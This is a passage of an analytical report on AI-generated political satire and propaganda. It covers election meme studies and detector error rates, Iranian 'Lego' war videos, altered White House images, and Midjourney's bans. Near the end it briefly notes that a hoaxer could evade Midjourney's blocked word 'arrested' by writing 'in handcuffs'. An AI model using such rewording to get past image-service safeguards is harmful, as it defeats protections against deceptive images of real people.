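Chang and colleagues call this practice "generative memesis", meaning that people use AI to create new pictures for memes instead of editing existing ones. Before image models, someone joining in a meme usually copied a familiar picture, changed the caption and passed it on. With an image model, they can ask for a new picture to suit the occasion, then decide which result to post and how to frame it.

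The term describes a real but limited change, since about 85 per cent of the memes in the collection were still traditional. The AI memes also drew on older formats. The Trump poster works only for people who know *Back to the Future*, and other users would find little to copy in a picture with nothing recognisable in it.

### Did the two parties use AI differently?

Chang and colleagues had a language model sort captions by whether they supported or attacked each party. The share of AI-generated memes was 16 per cent in posts supporting Democrats, 15.5 per cent in posts attacking Democrats, 14 per cent in posts attacking Republicans and 11 per cent in posts supporting Republicans. They conclude that Democratic-leaning users tended to use AI to support their own side, while Republican-leaning users more often used it to attack the other.

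The evidence is stronger for Republicans, with a gap of 4.5 points between attack and support. The Democratic gap is only two points, which sorting errors could explain, since the caption sorting was about 92 per cent accurate. The two sides used AI in attacks at almost the same rate. The captions show whom a post attacked but not how its author votes. Several of the most prominent accounts campaign for Palestinian rights, so left-wing critics of Biden's Gaza policy could have written some of the attacks on Democrats.

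AI-generated faces also looked slightly happier and less angry than photographed ones. Chang and colleagues think users may prefer cheerful pictures of politicians, but image models may also tend to generate smiling faces. The software that classified the expressions was trained only on real faces, so it may have misread the synthetic ones.

### One image in eight on X

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, found a much higher share on X. They collected 2.5 million images from posts that matched US election keywords between July and September 2024, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify each image as AI-generated or not. The model gave a usable answer for about 90 per cent of the images, and labelled 12.33 per cent of those as AI-generated. This figure includes images that were not memes or jokes.

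Nearly a quarter of the users who posted an image posted at least one that the model classed as AI-made. Most did so rarely, and a tenth of these users accounted for 80 per cent of the AI images. Chen and colleagues examined the 128 accounts whose AI images other users reposted most consistently. Of the 88 with a clear political leaning, 64 were right-leaning and 24 left-leaning. About 83 per cent of the 128 paid for X Premium, a subscription that gives their replies priority. Some behaved like automated accounts, although the bot-detection tool could score only those created before May 2023.

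GPT-4o achieved a high F1 score of 0.96 in a test of detecting AI-generated images among 2,400 pictures. But the AI images in that test came from places such as Midjourney's own website and a Reddit forum for DALL-E users. Election posts are full of screenshots, posters and repeatedly compressed copies, which are harder to judge.

Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, report that a later, more informative human check of Chen and colleagues' method found a false positive rate of 6.5 per cent and a false negative rate of 1.6 per cent. A false positive rate usually means the share of real pictures wrongly flagged as AI-generated. In that case, the true share of AI images was only about 6 per cent, because real pictures are so numerous that a small error rate produces many false alarms. If the 6.5 per cent instead refers to the share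 of flagged pictures that were real, the true share stays close to 12 per cent. "Roughly 12 per cent" is therefore the share that one detector flagged, and the real figure could be about half that.

### The Canadian election

Canadians voted on 28 April 2025, and Mark Carney's Liberals beat Pierre Poilievre's Conservatives. For *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2026), Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues collected 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit between 24 and 29 April. They call every AI-generated image a deepfake, including obvious cartoons.

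The researchers built a detector and trained it on more than five million real and synthetic pictures, many of them political. It flagged 5.9 per cent of the images they studied as synthetic: 7.9 per cent on X, 3.3 per cent on Reddit and 2.2 per cent on Bluesky. The Reddit figure comes from only 1,440 posts.

Livernoche and colleagues tested the detector on pictures from the same social media data, which makes its error rates more useful than those from the first GPT-4o test. It caught 77.9 per cent of the AI images and wrongly flagged 0.8 per cent of the real ones. The researchers conclude that their totals are, if anything, too low. That is probably true for X, where correcting for both kinds of error raises the estimated share of AI images to about 9 per cent. On Bluesky, where AI images were rarer, the same correction lowers the share to about 1.8 per cent, and more than a third of the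 flagged pictures would be real. These corrections are rough, since the 0.8 per cent comes from about eight mistakes.

Right-leaning accounts also posted a higher proportion of AI images in Canada. The detector flagged 9.2 per cent of their images, compared with 3.9 per cent for left-leaning accounts. Part of the gap arises because left-leaning users were more numerous on Bluesky, where AI images were rare regardless of leaning. On X alone, the figures were 9.7 and 6.5 per cent, and on Bluesky there was almost no difference. A language model estimated each user's leaning from their five most recent posts.

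### What were the Canadian images for?

Another AI model, Qwen3-VL, read each flagged image with its accompanying text and assigned it to one of seven categories.

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Defamatory | Mocking or attacking people or groups |
| Conspiratorial | Suggesting hidden control or corruption |
| Propaganda | Promoting a leader, party or ideology |
| Fabricated | Imitating realistic or news pictures |
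| Hate | Targeting identity groups |
| Benign | Symbolic, metaphorical or satirical political content |
| Non-political | Art and anything else unrelated to politics |

Benign and non-political images together made up 49.4 per cent of the total, just under half, though Livernoche and colleagues describe this as "most". The other five categories made up the rest. Defamatory images were far more common on X than on the other two platforms.

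AI images received only 0.5 per cent of all views on X, and those the researchers considered politically harmful received 0.1 per cent. Since AI images made up 7.9 per cent of the posts, the average one drew roughly a seventeenth as many views as the average real image. Accounts with large followings seldom posted AI images, and the comparison does not adjust for that, so it doesn't show that viewers disliked them. X does not seem to have treated AI posts differently, since 13.8 per cent of them had disappeared after six months, compared with 13 per cent of the others.

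The study gives no figure for satire, and one is hard to derive from its categories. It classes satire as benign and mockery as defamatory, but most political satire mocks somebody. A cartoon of Carney as a banker's puppet could be benign because it is satirical, defamatory because it attacks him, or conspiratorial because it hints at hidden control. Livernoche and colleagues do not report checking these classifications by hand. They say the categories describe the message a post appears to convey, not its author's real motive.

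An American example shows how a meme's meaning depends on context. In September 2024, Trump and his running mate, JD Vance, spread baseless claims that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. Michigan Public's *AI-generated images have become a new form of propaganda this election season* describes how pictures of Trump cuddling cats and ducks then flooded X. Someone who had missed the news would see a silly picture of a man with a duck. A supporter would see praise for Trump, which counts as propaganda under the Canadian scheme. A Haitian family in Springfield would see a false accusation against them repeated, and the image could help spread that accusation even if nobody believed Trump had held the duck.

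The fabricated images, which imitated real events, were less common in Canada but drew more views than most of the other political categories. Livernoche and colleagues consider them the greater danger because one believable picture at a tense moment could mislead more people than many obvious fakes.

### The crying child and the puppy

A picture of this kind spread in the United States a month before the 2024 election, after Hurricane Helene devastated parts of the south-east. It showed a crying girl in a boat on muddy floodwater, holding a wet puppy. On 3 October Amy Kremer, who represented Georgia on the Republican National Committee, posted it on X and wrote that it had been "seared into my mind".

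Other users soon noticed signs that the image was AI-generated. PolitiFact found three versions, in which the girl wore different clothes, sat in different boats and held dogs with different markings. In one she had a malformed hand. Travis (2024), in *Fact Check*, reports that detection software found "substantial evidence" of AI and that the picture had not appeared in any news coverage of the rescue efforts. X users attached a note that the picture was probably AI-generated.

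Senator Mike Lee of Utah, who had posted the picture with the words "Caption this photo", deleted it, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Kremer kept her post. "I don't know where this photo came from and honestly, it doesn't matter," she wrote, adding that it was "emblematic of the trauma and pain people are living through".

Her argument has some merit. Many people in the disaster area were suffering, and artists have long illustrated disasters with invented people. Matthew Barnidge of the University of Alabama told NPR that the idea of a truth deeper than the facts has a long history in Western philosophy. AbKa and Shah defended the Rafah picture on similar grounds, as a way to get people to engage with a real war.

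The picture of the girl looked like a news photograph, and people used it as evidence, whereas the Rafah picture worked more like a poster. Digital Camera World's *Politicians distraught over AI image of child and puppy* quotes the conservative columnist Buzz Patterson, who posted it with the words "Our government has failed us again." Another user claimed that the federal disaster agency had spent its money on illegal immigrants. A real photograph of a stranded child, with a known place and time, might support a complaint about slow rescuers, but this picture could not because the child never existed.

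Kremer could have made the same point with a real photograph of the flood, or by labeling the picture as an AI illustration. The art historian Ara Merjian told NPR that a realistic AI image of the singer Taylor Swift endorsing Trump would have caused no scandal if it had been a comic drawing instead. The pictures of Swift and the girl affected people because they looked like photographs.

Kremer's first post was probably misinformation, since she seems to have believed the picture was real. Her later position is harder to classify. She did not insist that the girl was real, so she was not lying, but she left up a post that would still mislead anyone who missed the note and her reply.

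404 Media's *Hurricane Helene and the 'Fuck It' Era of AI-Generated Slop* argues that one group of people knew the picture was fake and did not care, because it suited their view that the Biden administration had botched the hurricane response. Kremer's reply supports that, but nobody has counted how many others agreed with her. Renée DiResta, who researches online influence at Georgetown University, compares such posts to fandom because people share the images to show support for a candidate.

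A week later, after Hurricane Milton hit Florida, users mocked Kremer by posting absurd AI scenes in the same style as the picture, The Daily Dot reported. One showed an alligator comforting a crying girl in a boat. The posts satirized people who had been fooled by such images.

### What candidates' campaigns posted

Kremer held party office, but the picture she shared was of unknown origin. Gueorguieva and colleagues instead studied material that campaigns published in their own names. They listed 12,977 candidates for federal, state and local office between 2023 and 2025 and collected whatever campaign websites, X posts and emails they could find. An AI model, GPT-5.4-mini, flagged 6.1 per cent of 104,562 images, and a text detector flagged 7.6 per cent of about 30,000 pieces of writing.

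Campaigns almost never told voters when they used AI-generated content. The researchers examined 505 randomly chosen X posts that contained a flagged image and found no disclosure from the candidate or from X. Only one campaign website stated that it contained AI-generated content.

If a campaign uses an image model to make a picture of a smiling family, a busy factory or a rally crowd, voters may reasonably take it as a record of something that happened. They don't need a notice to recognize that a meme of Biden as a cyborg is invented. However, Gueorguieva and colleagues did not sort the images by subject, so many of the 505 may have been harmless backgrounds or obvious cartoons. The studies of ordinary users did not check for disclosure, so there is no evidence that campaigns were less open than those users about using AI.

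Some of the flagged pictures may also have been real, in which case the lack of a notice was not a failure to disclose. When Gueorguieva and colleagues tested their detector on 340 images from Chen and colleagues' study, it missed about a third of those previously classed as AI and flagged about a tenth of those classed as real. If it had flagged a tenth of the real campaign pictures, the share flagged would have exceeded 6.1 per cent even if no campaign had used AI. It must have wrongly flagged a smaller share of the campaign pictures, but it is unclear how much smaller.

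Campaigns could also often legally use AI without disclosing it. Twenty-six states had passed laws on AI in elections by 2025, but most cover only "materially deceptive" content. Overall, candidates in states with such laws did not use measurably less AI than others. Gueorguieva and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people who learned that a candidate had used AI found the candidate less authentic and less trustworthy, which gives campaigns a reason not to disclose it.

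Spending records show little about who made pictures with AI, because candidates who use free tools have no spending to report. Gueorguieva and colleagues found 129 candidates who had reported paying for AI tools, but only four had paid for one that can generate images or graphics.

Challengers used more AI than incumbents. On a scale from 0 (no AI content) to 1 (all AI content), incumbents scored 0.014 lower, or about 20 per cent less. Republicans scored only 0.003 higher than Democrats. Better-funded campaigns used slightly more AI, so the data do not support the idea that challengers use it because they have less money for designers.

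### Paid advertising in 2026

The party difference was much larger in paid advertising for the congressional elections of November 2026. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90 per cent of the ads. It also reports that spending was more than 3,000 times the total for the 2024 cycle, which implies that campaigns spent only about $60,000 on such ads in 2024. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) gave the running total three weeks earlier, so if both counts used the same method, campaigns spent about $50 million in the final weeks.

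Disclosure was more common in these ads than in the campaign posts on X, but most ads lacked it. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks American political advertising, found no AI disclaimer on 69 per cent of the AI ads it identified, and those ads accounted for 78 per cent of the spending. The true shares may be higher, because the project's researchers automatically count an ad that discloses AI but find an undisclosed one only if a journalist, an ad-tracking company or one of their own staff notices it.

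Some of these ads take the form of satire. In June 2026 the conservative group Citizens for Sanity aired an AI video of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. It showed him in a dress, singing a version of "My Favorite Things" that ridiculed his support for transgender people. Most viewers would recognise the song as a parody, but the ad did not disclose that it was AI-generated, and someone could believe that Talarico had performed it. A researcher told PolitiFact that candidates will have to spend more time answering false narratives when they should be promoting their own message. Unlike a user's meme, an ad also has a budget to keep showing it to voters who don't follow the account.

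### Likes, beliefs and votes

None of these counts measures what people believed. Someone may like a picture of Trump with a duck because it is funny, because they support him, or because a friend posted it. A comment may be a correction, and many of the people who looked at Kremer's post were probably there to laugh at it. A view means only that a picture appeared on a screen. The studies of ordinary users also covered only still images and text, so they leave out videos such as the parody of Harris that Elon Musk shared in July 2024.

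The counts are even weaker evidence of an effect on votes. To estimate that effect, researchers would need to compare the opinions or turnout of people who saw the images with those of similar people who did not. Exposure alone is a poor substitute because people who follow highly partisan accounts have usually made up their minds already. Brumfiel (2026) reported in *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere* that it was still unclear in September 2026 whether AI ads would bring people to the polls.

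Experiments that Chang and colleagues cite suggest that memes persuade few people. One tested political memes over a long period and found minimal effects, with some signs of backlash among strong partisans. Another tested memes about Justin Trudeau from the 2019 Canadian election and found marginal effects. Both experiments predate the spread of realistic AI images. In a more recent experiment on AI in campaigns, people strongly disapproved of deceptive uses but did not think less of the party responsible.

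Correcting a false picture may also not change political opinions. Michigan Public describes a study in which fact-checks of Trump changed Americans' beliefs about particular facts but not their feelings about him. In a similar Australian study, fact-checks did change people's feelings about politicians.

Individual cases are weak evidence at best. A candidate for mayor in Louisiana named a deepfake ad as one reason for losing, but losing candidates are not neutral judges of why they lost. The fake image of Taylor Swift endorsing Trump had a clearer consequence, because Swift cited AI images and misinformation as one reason for endorsing Harris. Harris lost the election, and nobody has measured whether either endorsement changed any votes.

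## Governments using AI satire: Iran war videos and White House memes

Election memes came mostly from private users, along with some campaigns. In 2026, similar satire became part of the war that began on 28 February, when the United States and Israel started striking Iran. Between then and a ceasefire in early April, Explosive Media, a small group in Tehran, released AI-generated videos in which a toy Donald Trump sweats, panics and loses. The White House also posted memes about the war and the administration's domestic opponents.

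### Trump as a toy figure

Explosive Media began in June 2025, around the end of an earlier twelve-day war between Israel and Iran. At first it made one-minute videos in Persian with human presenters, and few people watched them. According to RRM Canada's *Explosive Media*, an analysis by a Canadian government unit that tracks foreign propaganda, the group switched to English and to animated figures that look like Lego toys on 7 March 2026.

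Most of the videos are rap songs about American defeat. New Lines' *Slopaganda Comes of Age* describes one in which Trump plays dice in a casino, drifts over a graveyard of sunken American ships and sinks into a pile of "Epstein files", the US government's records on the financier and convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The word "L-O-S-E-R" keeps appearing, and a gravestone gives Trump's dates as 1946–2026. *AI-savvy pro-Iran groups troll America with Lego Movie-style propaganda videos* (McNeil, 2026) lists other subjects, including a bruise on Trump's hand, quarrels among his supporters and the confirmation hearing of his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. Few people outside the United States would follow all of these references, so the main audience was evidently American.

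The group's representative, who calls himself "Mr Explosive", said it chose Lego because "it is a world language". Toy figures also make images of war easier to share, because a coffin or a bombed school built from plastic bricks shows no blood, much as the Rafah picture showed no bodies. Critics quoted in *Lego Propaganda* (Tabriz, 2026) say this sanitises violence. A Chinese film had already used Lego figures in 2020 to mock America's response to Covid (404 Media, 2026).

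AI made the videos much quicker to produce. A member of the group said that its team, aged 19 to 25, could finish a two-minute video in under 24 hours. Darren Linvill, who studies online propaganda at Clemson University, said in RTÉ's *Slopaganda* that a few years ago such content would have taken weeks at the very least. This speed let the group respond to events while people were still talking about them.

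The videos reached a large audience, but its size is uncertain. RRM Canada estimates that at least 83 million users worldwide saw one of the videos in March 2026. Elsewhere it gives 83 million as the total number of views. One person can watch several videos, so the number of people may be much smaller. RRM Canada also considers 200 million users likely because platforms often removed the videos, but it does not show how it calculated that figure.

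RRM Canada also credits Iran's wider AI operations with more than a billion views in the first month, citing the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation. That figure seems to come from ISD's *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026), which counted views of every post by two networks of about 20 X accounts each. Some of the most popular posts were not satire. The larger network's most viewed one named the countries whose ships could pass through the Strait of Hormuz. Iranian diplomats shared some of the material, but ISD found no further evidence that a state was behind either network.

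### How independent is Explosive Media?

The group has described itself as a "student-led media team with a background in social activism", according to NDTV's *As Iran's Lego-Style War Videos Go Viral, Meet The Team Behind Them*. Mr Explosive says the team has fewer than ten people. Both claims could be true even if the group also works for the government.

Mahsa Alimardani, a director at the human rights organisation WITNESS, doubted the group's independence because of its internet access. Iran had severely restricted access during a crackdown on protests earlier in the year. She told the Associated Press that anyone with enough bandwidth to generate and upload such videos was "officially or unofficially cooperating with the regime". The group's access is good evidence that the authorities tolerated it, but does not show that they paid for the videos or chose their content.

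State media helped launch the videos. Tabriz cites the research company Graphika, which found that Iran's Tasnim news agency and Russia's RT were reposting the group's work on X within an hour. The reposts show approval, and perhaps coordination. But RRM Canada traced only about 4 million of the 83 million views to accounts in Iran or Russia, and concluded that state media mattered little after the first day. Coordinated accounts elsewhere could still have helped, and users can disguise their locations.

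The strongest evidence came from the group itself. In April 2026 Mr Explosive, who had previously called the operation "totally independent", told the BBC that the Iranian government was a "customer", The Jerusalem Post reported. According to RTÉ, he still claimed editorial independence. The admission doesn't establish who ordered any particular video, because a studio with a government customer can also make work on its own initiative. But viewers who took the group for student activists were missing an important fact about its customers.

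RRM Canada also found a personal connection to Saeed Jalili, who represents Iran's supreme leader on the national security council. A man who had presented more than twenty of the group's Persian videos appears to have worked on Jalili's social media team during the 2024 presidential election. In June 2025, Jalili's Telegram account told followers to find him at Explosive Media. The identification of the presenter rests partly on a strong resemblance between pictures, and even if it is correct, he may no longer work for Jalili. The Telegram post is stronger evidence, because Jalili or his staff had probably agreed to it. RRM Canada calls a link to Jalili likely, which is a fair reading, but in its summary it goes further and says it has "directly linked" the videos to the state.

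The group still denies that the government runs it. Gooya News' *پشت پرده کلیپ‌های لگویی جنگ* (2026) reports an interview with the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, posted on 30 November, in which Mr Explosive said the group earns money by selling and licensing its music. He also claimed that a member of the American military donates part of his monthly salary. Two days later, in Press TV's *Iranian animation studio explosive media featured in World’s 500 Most Influential Muslims* (2026), Iran's state broadcaster celebrated the group's inclusion in a list of influential Muslims.

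On this evidence, Explosive Media is probably a small private team that shares the government's cause, has political connections and takes some official commissions. The state's share of its income is unknown.

### A captured pilot and a blood-drinking prime minister

The videos mix real events with false ones. They often refer to the bombing of a girls' school in the town of Minab, which Iran says killed more than 150 people. They also show Iranian forces capturing the pilot of a downed American fighter jet, but US officials told the BBC that the airman was receiving treatment in Kuwait. Mr Explosive replied that possibly no pilot had been lost, which contradicts his own video, and that "only 13%" of what Trump says is based on facts. He offered no evidence that Iran had captured anyone.

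The accusation of antisemitism concerns images such as one of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drinking blood. Mr Explosive said that it represents Netanyahu's "atrocities" and that the videos are "anti-Zionist", not antisemitic. Since the Middle Ages, people have falsely accused Jews of murdering children for their blood, and mobs have killed Jews over the accusation. Showing a Jewish politician drinking blood repeats that accusation, whatever the maker intended. A critic of the war could show Netanyahu covered in blood without attacking Jews, as cartoonists have done with many warring leaders.

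The videos also include stories about Epstein and cannibalism. Kelsey Atherton of the Center for International Policy, an American think tank, told 404 Media that the videos attribute ordinary hawkishness to "a sinister and supernatural evil". Atherton nevertheless placed the best of them in an older tradition of propaganda that urges enemy soldiers to quit, like the pamphlets North Vietnam aimed at Black American troops.

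### The White House alters a photograph

The Trump administration had been posting AI cartoons for months before the war. In January 2026, officers arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, over a protest at a church in Minnesota. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem's account posted a photograph of the arrest. The official White House account then posted a version realistically altered to show Levy Armstrong crying.

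When people objected, Kaelan Dorr, the deputy communications director, wrote that the "memes will continue". Another press official shared a post that mocked the critics. Fortune's *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'* (2026) quotes Zach Henry, a Republican consultant who praised the White House's social media work, as saying that people who spend a lot of time online would "instantly recognize it as a meme". Henry said older viewers might miss the joke, but would ask their children or grandchildren about the picture because it looked real. He added that a fierce reaction would also help it spread.

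Henry's point about insiders is reasonable, since many jokes work only for people who know the format. But he concedes in his defence that other people would see a real-looking picture and not know what it was, and some of them would not ask anyone.

If a cartoonist had drawn Levy Armstrong in a lake of her own tears, viewers would have understood the drawing as an opinion, that she was weak or that the government had defeated her. They could have found it cruel or funny without being misled about the arrest. The altered picture looked like a record of the event, as the picture of the girl with the puppy had. But most of it was true. Unlike the girl, Levy Armstrong is a real person, and officers did arrest her, so a viewer who looked up the story would have found it confirmed. The false part was how she had behaved, which is what someone would look at a photograph of an arrest to find out.

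Nothing in the altered picture indicated exaggeration, and viewers who had not seen the original in Noem's post had nothing to compare it with. It therefore fits the definition of a deepfake, although its makers called it a meme. David Rand, a professor of information science at Cornell University, thought they used the word to present the picture as a joke and so protect the White House from criticism for manipulating it. He found the picture's purpose "much more ambiguous" than that of the earlier cartoons. It was disinformation if the staff expected people to believe the tears were real, but nobody has shown what they expected.

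Michael Spikes, who researches media literacy at Northwestern University, objected that a government has a responsibility to give people accurate information. Ramesh Srinivasan of the University of California, Los Angeles, feared that other officials would take the White House's conduct as permission to post their own unlabelled fakes. Both concerns are plausible, but neither man claimed to have measured a loss of trust.

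### Trump as Jesus

On 13 April 2026, Trump posted an AI image of himself in a white robe and red sash, holding light in one hand and reaching towards a sick man's forehead with the other. The image also included an American flag and a bald eagle. It ridiculed nobody, so it wasn't satire, and it was unlikely to be mistaken for a news photograph.

People on Trump's own side objected that the post was blasphemous. The conservative commentator Megan Basham called it "OUTRAGEOUS blasphemy" and urged him to seek forgiveness. An administration official told The Washington Post that it was "sacrilegious at best". The post soon disappeared from his account. Trump said he had thought the picture showed him as a doctor, which is hard to believe because it showed him in a biblical robe with light coming from his hand.

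New Lines argues that the image of Trump as Christ caused trouble because its realistic style left nothing to the imagination and led supporters to take Trump literally. A simpler explanation is the subject itself, since many Christians would also have objected to a watercolour of the same scene.

Two days later, Iran's embassy in Tajikistan posted a version in which Jesus punches Trump into hell. It had more than 17 million views within 24 hours, according to *AI propaganda memes are the unexpected frontline of Trump's war with Iran* (Alpert, 2026). The embassy only had to add a new ending, because the scene came from Trump and his critics had already accused him of blasphemy.

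The White House's war memes were meant for a narrower audience. One video from early March combined footage of real strikes with clips from *Braveheart*, *Top Gun* and other films, a method that requires no AI. The actor Ben Stiller demanded that the White House remove a clip from his film *Tropic Thunder*, and wrote that "War is not a movie." The press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, defended the videos by saying that they had drawn more than 2 billion impressions in a few days, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Pro-Trump Propaganda Is Generating Billions of Impressions*. That total includes views by people who were appalled by the videos. Linvill thought the videos succeeded with their intended audience, Trump's existing supporters, and compared them to a domestic election campaign.

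### "Slopaganda" and existing beliefs

Journalists soon called both governments' output "slopaganda". *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) describes "slop" as a dismissive name for AI content that is low-effort, mass-produced and derivative. In *Slopaganda*, Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard (2025) combined the word with "propaganda" and defined the result as unwanted AI-generated content spread to manipulate beliefs for political ends.

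Their definition is narrower than its wording suggests. They meant large volumes of material aimed at particular groups, and they excluded Trump's fake endorsement from Taylor Swift because it was a single post that relied on his huge following. The altered arrest photograph and the Jesus picture would be excluded for the same reason. Explosive Media produces a steady supply, but "unwanted" hardly fits songs that people search for and share. Popular use is looser. Axios' *The first AI-era war is a "slopaganda" battle to control memes* (2026) applies the word to viral, cheap and easily shared AI content, including the Jesus picture. Two of the people who coined the word have since also used it for the war, in an article republished as *Lego To Deepfakes* (Alfano and Klincewicz, 2026).

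Many commentators say that such images strengthen what people already believe and rarely change anyone's mind. Klincewicz and colleagues explain that people accept information more readily when it fits what they already think (confirmation bias) and remember negative and emotional material better. A person who already considers Trump corrupt will easily absorb a video of him drowning in Epstein files, while a loyal supporter will reject it. A later correction may not undo the effect, because false information often continues to influence people's reasoning after they learn it is false.

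The same paper also gives a reason to expect some persuasion. In the illusory truth effect, which psychologists have studied since the 1970s, people rate a statement as more believable after hearing or reading it several times, whether or not it is true. Someone with no opinion about why the war began could hear in twenty catchy songs that Trump wanted to bury the Epstein files, and come to find it plausible. Klincewicz and colleagues did not test either mechanism on AI propaganda, and they called for more research on how repetition works alongside other influences.

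Other support for the claim is mostly interpretation. Alpert, who worked in the Biden administration before beginning a doctorate on AI and democracy, writes that the Lego videos do not try to convince anyone of anything new but give people "a new ally in their fight". New Lines compares them to a Rorschach test, in which people see what they wish. ISD concludes that the two X networks it studied aimed to amuse their audience, not to convince or deceive it. That conclusion fits poorly with ISD's own evidence. The networks posted unlabelled AI footage of captured American soldiers and damaged Israeli cities. Posts by one of them about Netanyahu's supposed death drew more than 43 million views, and a false report of a death has little humour and is useful mainly if people believe it.

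In *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) studied the people who make and counter such material in India and Taiwan. They found that deception was not the main reason for using AI. The Indian creators wanted to persuade, and often made their use of AI obvious to reduce legal and reputational risks. An obviously AI-generated cartoon can therefore be a serious attempt to change opinions. However, the study examined what creators intended, not whether they changed viewers' minds.

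If the commentators are right, an experiment would find that the Lego videos make opponents of the war more certain but hardly change the views of supporters and undecided people. The older experiments on election memes give this some support because they found very small effects on opinion, but they did not use wartime videos with catchy songs.

Without such a test, the war's unpopularity makes the videos' influence very hard to judge. A Pew poll found that 61 per cent of Americans disapproved of Trump's handling of the conflict, so a large audience already agreed with part of the videos' message. Some viewers seem to have treated the videos as more than entertainment. The singer of the rock band the Strokes told a festival crowd that the videos had "more facts than local news".

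The videos may also have affected what people were thinking about. Emma Briant, an expert on information warfare at the University of Notre Dame, told RTÉ that attention had moved from the Iranian government's brutality to Trump and the war. The UN estimates that government forces killed thousands of people in the crackdown on the protests. Briant mainly blames Trump for the change, and the war would have drawn attention away even without the videos. But the videos could still matter, even if they change no opinions, because they take up time that viewers might have spent on reports about the killings.

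### What changes when a state makes the joke

Daumier went to prison for drawing a king, and the Kenyan coffin pictures put their makers in danger because Ruto led a state. When the state makes the satire, the people it mocks are the ones in danger. The government that posted the false picture of Levy Armstrong had just arrested her. Trump has also posted an AI video of himself dropping excrement from a fighter jet on people protesting against him. The video is a problem even though nobody would believe it, because Trump commands the armed forces and the federal police, and some protesters could reasonably wonder whether his contempt would affect how officers treated them.

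Iran was the weaker side against the United States, so a toy Trump looks like traditional mockery of the powerful, but at home the government holds the power. When Mr Explosive dismissed the protests as a "Trump-funded coup", he repeated the government's excuse for killing its own citizens. Critics of the regime have borrowed the Lego style for a video of Iran's new leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, fleeing from the public. Making such a video inside Iran would be far riskier than what Explosive Media does.

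A connection to a state can also make a joke more frightening. In July 2026, after the death of the American senator Lindsey Graham, Explosive Media released a video in which a cloaked figure scares him into a fatal heart attack. A medic then ticks "Lindsey" off a list, and the next name is "Laura". The caption asked, "Who's next?" The right-wing activist Laura Loomer took the video as a death threat, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran regime-backed Lego propaganda threatens Laura Loomer*.

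Loomer had better grounds for calling the video a threat than Ruto's officials had for calling a student's coffin picture one. The video presents one death as a killing and names the next target, and the Iranian government is a customer of the group that made it. In 2022 American prosecutors charged a member of Iran's Revolutionary Guards with plotting to murder John Bolton, a former national security adviser. None of this proves that anyone planned to attack Loomer. The group may only have wanted to frighten her, but that would still make the video a threat. X removed the video and locked the group's account. By the group's own count, the video had 1.9 million views before it was removed.

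When a government hides its sponsorship of a meme, viewers lose a reason to be sceptical. Iran's embassies post AI memes under their own names, which *Iran's diplomats launch a meme war* (Sikora and Bodnar, 2026) describes as "shitposting" used as statecraft. Viewers can tell whose interests a joke serves when an embassy posts it, but not when it seems to come from students. One of the networks ISD studied used names such as "Mojtaba Khamenei Parody", probably to get round X's ban on impersonation, so a parody label can also be a disguise.

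However, disclosure might not have slowed the videos much. The British channel GB News shared one on TikTok with text calling it propaganda from Iranian state television, and it still drew a large audience. The attribution was doubtful, but viewers had been told the video was propaganda. YouTube closed the group's channel in April for violent content, not for concealing a sponsor. Iran's foreign ministry accused the United States of trying to "suppress the truth", although Iran's government was blocking its citizens' access to the internet.

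Officials can also use humour to avoid correcting a falsehood, a form of the "just joking" defence familiar from 4chan. An Iranian embassy animation showed Israel controlling American policy like a puppeteer. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL) argues that the cartoon form made an old claim about secret Jewish power easier to share and to deny.

One way to answer the defence that a post is a joke is to ask whether it still makes a factual claim. The scene of Trump sinking into a pile of files is an insult and an insinuation, and fact-checking it would be pointless. But the claims that Iran captured an American pilot and that Levy Armstrong wept are either true or false, even when toy soldiers act out the first. The White House could have corrected the second by reposting the photograph from Noem's account.

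## What image services let users make of politicians

Most private users who can't draw depend on a hosted image service, and the company that runs it can refuse their requests. In spring 2023, two sets of Midjourney images tested what such a company would allow. One showed police arresting Donald Trump, and the other showed Republican politicians as drag queens.

### An invented arrest and a drag show

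In March 2023, New York prosecutors seemed about to charge Trump over a hush-money payment to Stormy Daniels, a former adult film star. Eliot Higgins, the founder of the investigative website Bellingcat, asked Midjourney to depict the arrest and posted 50 of the results on Twitter. The images show police seizing Trump outside a building that resembles Trump Tower, his children reacting, and Trump going to jail. In a later batch he escapes and eats burgers in what looks like a McDonald's. Higgins told BuzzFeed News that he found the story amusing and "didn't intend to do any clever criticism".

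Some Twitter users believed that the arrest was real. Lajka and Marcelo (2023), in *That photo of Trump being tackled by police isn’t what you think*, reported on the pictures for the Associated Press under a headline about "a new era of AI disinformation". Higgins was not trying to deceive anyone, so "disinformation" doesn't fit what he did. But the arrest scenes looked enough like photographs to count as deepfakes, and they were easier to believe because a real arrest seemed likely. Higgins saw little danger because Midjourney's faces "always look a bit weird", but newer models have largely removed that safeguard.

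Higgins then lost access to Midjourney, apparently because of the pictures, and the company blocked the word "arrested". The block would stop a teacher from illustrating the arrest of Rosa Parks, but a hoaxer could try "in handcuffs" instead.

Midjourney also banned an artist named Brown, who had posted invented scenes of politicians having affairs. Futurism notes that the ban came only after the series drew attention on Reddit. Brown had run into blocked prompts before but had never lost his account, and Midjourney gave him no direct reason. In both cases the company seems to have reacted to publicity, so a user who made the same pictures but didn't publicize them might not have been banned.

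Companies also had legal reasons to be careful. Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, warned that developers could be liable if their products directly enabled "reasonably foreseeable" harms, according to the Press Herald.

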